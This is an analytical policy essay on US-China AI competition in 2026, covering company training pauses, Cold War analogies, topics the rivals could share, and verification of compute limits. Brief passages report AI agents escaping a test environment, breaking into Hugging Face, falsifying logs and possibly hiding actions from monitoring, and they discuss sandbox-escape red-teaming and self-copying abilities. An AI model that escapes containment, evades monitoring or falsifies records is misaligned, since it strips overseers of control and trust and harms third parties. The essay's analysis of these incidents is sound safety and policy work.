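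Trump's record on chips suggests that beating China was only one of his aims. He allowed H200 sales to Chinese companies, which a president mainly worried about being overtaken would have been reluctant to do. He has also accepted safety measures that do not slow anyone down, such as September's voluntary accord with AI companies. The evidence fits a president who wants to be first, likes what the AI boom does for the economy, and finds China a useful reason to refuse limits. It does not show that he would have accepted limits if there were no rivalry with China.

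#### The Foreign Ministry

China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. Global Times had called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China.

Beijing said it objected to containment, and there was plenty of that in the essay. The timing made matters worse, because a few days earlier the FBI and two other US agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models, an accusation China's Commerce Ministry called groundless. Beijing may also, or instead, have objected because a country trying to catch up has little to gain from a slowdown, whoever proposes it and on whatever terms.

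It is impossible to tell from the episode which of these explanations is right, because nobody had offered China a slowdown without chip controls attached. Describing Beijing's difficulty, Lee asks "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if Washington wants help with frontier safety while it restricts China's access to computing power. Guo did not say that China would accelerate. Within two weeks Xi had agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel, neither of which limits development.

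### The pauses of 2026

American companies slowed some of their work, although China had promised nothing in return. OpenAI acted first, after the Hugging Face attack. In August it paused some training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Anthropic's main delay came in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented it as one of several voluntary steps towards the laws he wants.

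| Company | What it paused or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for models it meant to release | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier training run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | At most 11 days, from the incident on 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining, the first and largest stage, of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
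| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training |

OpenAI has not said how much its pauses cost. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a delay that Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) connects with the broader push for a slower pace. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how, during the September pause, the company moved training into offline environments and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. METR and Redwood separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards,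 but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

More is public about what Anthropic gave up when it delayed pretraining its next frontier model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved over 100technical employees to safety work from teams that make models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* adds that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him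 on "costly delays" but gives no figure.

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading, at almost $99. They had earlier fallen below the offer price of $83, after the company joined the stock market on 19 November. One morning's trading in a nervous market is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that shareholders make any delay impossible.

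Some critics think the steps are too small to matter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei proposes slowing to 85. If six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, as Häggström supposes, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Amodei recommended waits of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and six of those would add roughly one to one and a half years.

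METR has found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If that lasted for a year, a company that lost six weeks to a delay would still make as much progress that year as it would have made in about 90 weeks at the old pace.

The pauses count against the simple view that nobody in a race slows down until the rival does. They count less against the view that the leader has room for some caution. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months, and the American lead might not shrink at all while OpenAI and Google continue. Amodei opposes a full stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he tells people who cite China as a reason against any delay that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz accepts this. Nobody has yet tested whether American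 companies would pause for long enough to lose that advantage.

The pauses also show which concerns can compete with fear of a rival. OpenAI stopped because of what its own models had done. It didn't need better news from China to stop, and such news alone would not have been enough. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain. Its February policy did not require it to stop unless it had a significant lead, and Amodei's own estimate suggests that it did not have one over OpenAI. Concern about safety, a wish to influence legislation, and the company's reputation with its staff are all plausible reasons.

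### The German bomb

The United States has raced against an imagined rival before. Refugee scientists warned Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and fear of being second helped start the Manhattan Project. But by the summer of 1942, the German authorities had decided against a large effort to build a bomb in time to use in the war.

In November 1944 an American intelligence mission reached Strasbourg and found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that German researchers had not even achieved a chain reaction. He later recalled telling an officer that the Americans would now not need to use their own bomb, and the officer replying that they would use it if they had it.

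Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who later helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, left Los Alamos when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, but almost nobody followed him. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed up the project than after Germany surrendered. The first bomb test took place on 16 July 1945, more than two months after the surrender and eight months after documents captured in Strasbourg indicated that Germany had no bomb.

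The United States had started the race because it misjudged its rival, but by the time it corrected the mistake, it had other reasons to continue the project. It was still fighting Japan, it had spent most of what would be about $2 billion, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat recalled the project's head, General Leslie Groves, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

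### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans believed it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet production. Official estimates of Soviet missile numbers fell as evidence improved but stayed too high.

| Date | US intelligence estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles |
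|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |
| **Actual number, 1961** | **About 4 launchers** |

In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap", the claim that the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, and won. Dwight Eisenhower had suspected from U-2 spy plane photographs that the United States was ahead, but he would not reveal the photographs. By late 1961 the United States had several dozen of these missiles, more than the Soviet Union had.

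Less than three weeks after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that there was no missile gap. Kennedy still asked Congress that March for more missile submarines and the capacity to build Minuteman missiles twice as fast. The country eventually deployed 1,000 of them. McNamara reportedly considered this the smallest number Congress would accept, since the Air Force wanted far more. As with the atomic bomb, the programme had gained supporters whose reasons did not depend on the original fear.

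Publicity about the true numbers may also have caused harm. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. Washington had found this information reassuring, but it alarmed Moscow, and historians count Soviet inferiority among the reasons Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba the following year.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Germany had no serious atomic bomb programme, and the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles when Americans feared a "missile gap", but Chinese AI is only months behind American AI. Americans may misjudge the size of their lead or Beijing's intentions, but China would still be a rival even if they had perfect information.

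Satellites could settle the argument about missiles because a launcher is large, stays in one place and has an obvious purpose. An AI equivalent of the September 1961 estimate would have to cover unreleased models, which satellites can't photograph.

Missiles also earned nothing for the country that built them beyond the contractors' profits, whereas Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion soon after it went public. Its owners and competitors would still want better models if China stopped competing. That makes the AI race more likely to outlast its original reason, as past races have.

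The AI race differs from the missile race in two other ways that favour restraint. An AI model can break into other people's computers while its developers are testing it, which gave OpenAI a kind of reason to pause in August and September that neither superpower had with its missiles. An American pause in AI would probably also slow the Chinese laboratories that learn from American models, whereas Soviet engineers would have gained on the Americans if Kennedy had stopped building missiles in 1961.

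## What the two sides could share or verify

The American pauses of 2026 required nothing from China, but a joint limit, or even a shared safety test, would require the two countries to exchange information that each might prefer to keep private. It helps to sort the possible subjects by whether sharing information would reduce a risk to both countries and whether it would give the rival a capability. For many subjects, whether the rival gains a capability depends on how much detail is shared.

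Guest and Williams (2024) applied the second question to unofficial dialogues in *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and identified two dangers. The first is proliferation, which means spreading knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, such as a training method. The second is disclosure, which means revealing how good a country's systems already are, for example by sharing a secret test score. Disclosure can do harm even if the rival learns no technique, because the rival can then plan around a known strength or attack a known weakness.

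People can also disclose information by accident. If American scientists keep bringing up AI-designed bioweapons, their Chinese counterparts may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an American laboratory has a model that can design one. They may draw a similar conclusion if they learn that a developer has suddenly tightened its precautions. Guest and Williams therefore favour discussions based on published research, though they accept that unpublished findings would make the talks more useful.

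### Locks for Soviet weapons

The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for such locks, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans, so the United States gained from better Soviet locks. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about American warheads.

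That willingness had limits, because engineers built later locks deeper into the weapon and explaining them would have revealed more about the weapon itself. The United States reportedly refused to share the technology with China in the 1990s for that reason. After 2001 it helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but did not supply the locks, and Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American devices would contain a hidden off switch.

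AI is closer to the later cases. A developer cannot usually add a safety method to a finished model, and a method that makes a model obey its operators may also make it more useful to an army. Private companies own most of the methods, so a president cannot simply hand them over. The gift to Moscow also required no inspection, because the United States gave up nothing that depended on whether the Soviets installed the locks. A limit on AI development would require inspection, because each country would be accepting it on the condition that the other complied.

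### Five subjects

| Subject | Risk to both countries | What the rival might gain | Safer form to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | A developer overlooks a dangerous ability | Techniques for bringing out that ability | Testing standards |
| Incident reports | An accident looks like an attack | Knowledge of a model's strength and a victim's weakness | Common definitions and a short list of facts |
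| Security of model weights | Criminals steal a powerful model | A guide to the defences | General standards |
| Alignment research | A system acts against its operators | More useful AI | Methods that add safety but little usefulness |
| Biological and cyber test results | Terrorists or criminals misuse a model | Recipes, and a measure of progress towards a weapon | Thresholds, or results for published models |

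#### Evaluation methods

Guest and Williams divide an AI model's dangerous abilities into offensive ones, such as knowing how to make a bioweapon, and evasive ones, such as copying itself to a server that the developer does not control. They consider tests for evasive abilities safer to share. To find out what a model can do, testers often have to improve its performance with careful instructions or extra training. Explaining how to do this for bioweapons would help a rival build them, whereas it is harder to see why a government would want an AI that escapes its control.

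That distinction has looked weaker since July 2026. The OpenAI agents that escaped from their test also broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs, so the skills that helped them evade their operators also helped them attack someone else. Guest and Williams had already noted that tests of autonomous copying might help people build better agents of every kind.

Even a testing technique that looks harmless can be valuable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Developers later built the idea into their products.

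#### Incident reports

Sharing definitions is safer than sharing the full reports that the planned incident channel might carry. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies don't disclose. Bucknall and colleagues suggest agreeing on what an incident is, how serious it must be to require a report, and who should receive which facts. Each country could then record its own cases in a form the other could read, and decide later which to share.

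#### Security of model weights

A model's weights are the trained parameters that determine what it can do, so anyone who steals them has the model. Guest and Williams warn that detailed information about how a company protects its weights could help others get past the protection. Bucknall and colleagues are more hopeful about joint work on encryption and on ways for an outsider to confirm that a company has adequate security without seeing the weights. They cite international standards for cryptography, which let countries agree on a framework while keeping their own implementations secret. The two positions are compatible because a standard can specify how strong protection must be without revealing how any particular company protects its weights.

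The dispute over distillation gives American companies another reason to be cautious. Chinese companies have less to protect because they publish the weights of most of their best models, though a Chinese industry report warned of model theft as early as 2021.

#### Alignment research

Alignment research is meant to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of it has also made AI much more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This reduces harmful behaviour, and it also makes the model a better assistant for its users, who could include an intelligence agency.

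Guest and Williams list three areas where this side effect should be small:

- Anomaly detection looks for signs that a system is behaving unusually, for example because its input is unlike anything in its training data.
- Power aversion aims to stop a system from acquiring money or influence that its task does not require.
- Multi-agent safety deals with what happens when AI systems interact.

Multi-agent safety is the strongest candidate for cooperation. Chinese and American AI agents will interact on the same websites and markets, and neither country can test those interactions properly with only its own agents. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between fairly simple trading programs helped make American share prices plunge within minutes.

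#### Biological and cyber test results

Governments can use the results of biological tests to judge whether a model could help a terrorist, so these results matter more than most. They are also the most dangerous to share in full. A good biological test contains questions that only a specialist would think to ask, along with the correct answers. The score could also guide someone trying to make a model better at designing weapons.

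Saying only that an unreleased model has crossed a threshold doesn't reveal how to build it, but does reveal something about what it can do. Open-weight models don't raise this problem, because anyone can test them. American and British institutes have already published cyber test results for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, all of which Beijing could have found out itself.

### Why the studies differ

Siddiqui and colleagues instead looked for subjects by finding common ground in what governments and companies had written. They took 430 passages from 30 Chinese and 14 American documents and sorted them with a classification, adapted from Georgetown University, that covers both AI risks and ways of governing AI. They rated overlap as strong when most or all of the material agreed, moderate when it partly agreed but had clear differences, and weak when most of the evidence pointed to different views.

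| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Failures in unusual conditions; bias; unexplained decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; simulated attacks; outside audits; registration; watermarks |
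| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; liability; controls on inputs; pilot schemes |

The moderate rating for dangerous capabilities leaves out a difference in how the two countries have assessed them, which matters for joint testing. An evaluation by CAICT, an institute that advises the Chinese government, treated hazardous chemicals as content a model should not produce, in the same broad class as gambling and pornography. Under Biden's executive order, the concern was how much a model would help someone make a weapon, compared with what they could already find on the internet. A model that repeated textbook facts about a poison that are of no use to an attacker could fail the first test and pass the second. The gap has probably narrowed, since China's 2025 safety framework names the misuse of AI for such weapons.

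The American passages are also more out of date now that Trump has revoked Biden's AI order, because 161 of the 189 came from the executive branch. The weak overlap on disclosure is a bad sign for any exchange of test results, because a government can't share results that it doesn't require companies to report.

Bucknall and colleagues did not ask what the two countries already agree on. They asked what could go wrong if their engineers worked together, and considered four dangers:

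- The work makes AI more powerful everywhere.
- It helps the rival more than it helps the other side.
- It reveals other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid.
- It gives someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They judged that the two sides could cooperate more easily on verification research and shared protocols than on joint infrastructure or evaluations. Protocols mostly write down what both sides know, though a government may try to write a standard that favours its own companies. Shared computers for safety research could also be used to train harmful systems.

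Researchers disagree most about evaluations. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities, while Bucknall and colleagues put evaluations among the harder areas, and Guest and Williams approve of only some. They differ largely because they have different activities in mind. Officials can discuss which abilities to test for without access to a model, but a joint exercise may give foreign engineers privileged access to the model and the system that tests it.

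The three studies are not independent. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum was a lead author of both 2025 papers, and Guest and Williams thank him for his help with the third. All three are careful arguments about cooperation that has mostly not happened, so nobody knows how much would leak in practice.

### Exchanging testing practice

Proposals from both countries now lean towards testing. Two months before Bessent spoke of exchanging best practices, Xiao suggested that a joint technical working group meet regularly to compare evaluation methods, ways of classifying risks, and what each country expects of developers before they release a model. Gilad Abiri also chose testing in Caixin, arguing that a system for reporting incidents helps only after something has gone wrong.

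An exchange could begin with models that both countries already have, so neither side would learn anything about an unreleased system. A Chinese and an American institute would each run the same published tests on GLM-5.2 and on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then compare the scores. If one institute got 40% and the other 60%, they would check whether they had given the model different instructions, tools or numbers of attempts. A common threshold would be useless if the same model passed in Beijing and failed in Washington.

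The institutes could then compare what each requires in a safety report, including who runs the tests and which results delay a release. They would share results for unreleased models last, if at all. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of test environments that keep the test data private, which might eventually let one side test a model without sharing its test questions.

Software for joint tests should be open to inspection, because neither country would trust a program from the other that it couldn't inspect. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database announced a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude and that Alibaba then stopped using the model internally. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes a testing program, Inspect, that either side could examine. Xiao also asked both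 governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a round of talks, and Washington issued its remote-access rule 11 days before the round planned for 27 November.

### How verification would work

Verification is narrower than evaluation because it checks a claim somebody has already made instead of trying to discover something about a model. For example, finding out which data a company used for training is evaluation, while confirming that it used the data it named is verification. Because of this narrower scope, Bucknall and colleagues think verification research is unlikely to make AI more powerful. Most verification proposals concentrate on computing power, which is easier to measure than intentions.

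The main methods would work together:

- Declarations. Each government lists its data centres above an agreed size, with their owners, power supply and number of chips.
- Imagery and power. Satellites photograph buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, and infrared images show whether a site is giving off heat. Electricity records indicate how much equipment it can run.
- Chip records. Manufacturers and buyers record how many chips they made and where each one went. An inspector can compare the serial numbers with those on the racks.
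- Inspections. Visitors count equipment, look at the cables between servers and interview staff.
- Hardware that reports its workload. A protected part of a chip keeps a signed log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, or a separate device records traffic between servers. An inspector can then pick a piece of the work at random and have it run again to see whether the result matches the log.

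*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) arranges verification methods in six layers, some on the chip, some outside it and some that depend on people, and also considers programmes for whistleblowers. If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, a violation would escape all six only once in 64 times. But a government that planned to cheat would try to defeat all of them together, so the real chance of escape would be higher.

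Cold War scientists tested verification methods before treaties depended on them. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Americans and Soviets measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped bring a stalled treaty into force two years later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an international research cluster could be used to test verification methods for AI. If an inspector were fooled in a trial there, no real secret project would go undetected as a result.

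### A site with 145,000 chips

Suppose an agreement requires governments to declare any training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations or more, five times the general reporting threshold in Biden's order. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the theoretical maximum for Nvidia's H100. The run therefore needs

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds.

A hundred days is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, so the developer needs about 145,000 chips running the whole time. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts, the site draws about 200 megawatts. That is the output of a modest power station, and a site using that much power is very hard to hide from a satellite.

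An outside observer who knows a site's power supply can calculate the maximum computation it could use for training. With H100s, a 200-megawatt site cannot do much more than 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Newer chips that do twice as much work for the same electricity would double that maximum, so the observer also needs chip records or an inspection. The observer cannot calculate a minimum, because the chips may be idle or in use answering customers' questions.

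| Question | From outside | With an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Does a large computing site exist? | Yes | Yes |
| How many chips does it have? | A range | A count |
| Could it carry out the run? | Probably | Yes or no |
| Is it training a model now? | A guess from the power pattern | A better guess, or an answer if reliable logs exist |
| How capable is the model? | No answer | No answer without testing the model |

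Power use can help show whether chips are training a model or serving users. Thousands of chips in a training run often calculate and pause together, while a chatbot's power use rises and falls with demand over the day. An operator could disguise the difference with batteries or pointless calculations. Power use would also look much the same for one training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations as for ten runs a tenth of that size, none of which the agreement would cover.

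### Objections and replies

Better algorithms make any fixed threshold less useful. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching the result of the 145,000-chip run two years later would take about 18,000 chips and 25 megawatts. The parties could lower the threshold each year, but it would eventually cover universities and ordinary businesses. A limit on computing power can therefore delay a capability but not prevent it permanently. It can still slow the most advanced work, because the developers with the best algorithms also want the most chips.

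A developer could also split the work among several sites. Ten sites would need 14,500 chips and 20 megawatts each. With 145 sites, each would need only 1,000 chips and might pass for an ordinary company data centre. Training over long distances is slower and harder to organise, though newer methods need much less communication between sites. But the developer would still need at least 145,000 chips in total, so chip records would reveal sites that satellites miss, if the records were complete.

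Export controls make honest chip declarations unlikely in China. A Chinese company that declared smuggled Nvidia chips would be giving American prosecutors evidence against its suppliers. Washington might have to promise not to use declarations in export cases, which Congress would strongly oppose. Beijing would have to reveal how many chips its own factories produce, which would help the United States judge whether its controls were working.

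Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips may also notice its security systems and their weaknesses. The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed planes over each other's territory, dealt with a similar problem by limiting the instruments. The planes carried approved cameras with a set resolution, and the country being observed could examine the aircraft first or insist on supplying its own. Someone inspecting an AI data centre might likewise bring a sealed meter that measured only total computing work. Some proposed devices would work without information about the chip's design. But the host would still want to take the meter apart, and the inspector would want proof that the host had not altered it.

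The hardest objection is that an agreement on the size of training runs could leave out most other AI work and so miss an important advance. Running a finished model for users, known as inference, can take place at many small sites. Research involves thousands of short experiments, and AI agents increasingly do some of this work. In modern reinforcement learning, a model produces enormous numbers of trial answers, so part of its training looks like inference.

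Reliable logs and repeated calculations could help verify declared inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* has separate appendices on reproducing inference exactly and on checking non-AI work in data centres. The objection largely holds for research, though whistleblowers might reveal work that no machine records. Whistleblowers would face far greater danger in China than in the United States, so this method would reassure Beijing more than Washington.

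### What exists in 2026

Neither government has announced any arrangement to verify limits on AI. Declarations, satellite images and simple inspections require no new technology, and private analysts already estimate the size of data centres from photographs and building permits. These methods could help verify an agreement to declare large data centres, but not a ban on a particular kind of training.

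Mathematical proofs that a model will behave as specified are much further off. Bucknall and colleagues found existing methods inadequate for language models and complex agents. Methods that check what chips are doing are more advanced but not ready for use between rivals. Nvidia's recent chips can produce a signed report about their own state, which lets a customer check a machine rented from a cloud company. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional software to show which country a chip is in.

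Checks under a treaty would have to work on machines that the government being checked owns and can open. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could steal the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove they are genuine. The researchers could then undermine the reports from Nvidia chips in the same server. Better seals and tamper-resistant casings may help, but designers have to assume that a state can spend far more on an attack.

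Beijing also has reasons to distrust chips with built-in monitoring. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, after members of Congress proposed compulsory location tracking for chips. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors. A device that both governments could accept would probably need a published design that each could examine, build in its own factories and test against the other's copy.
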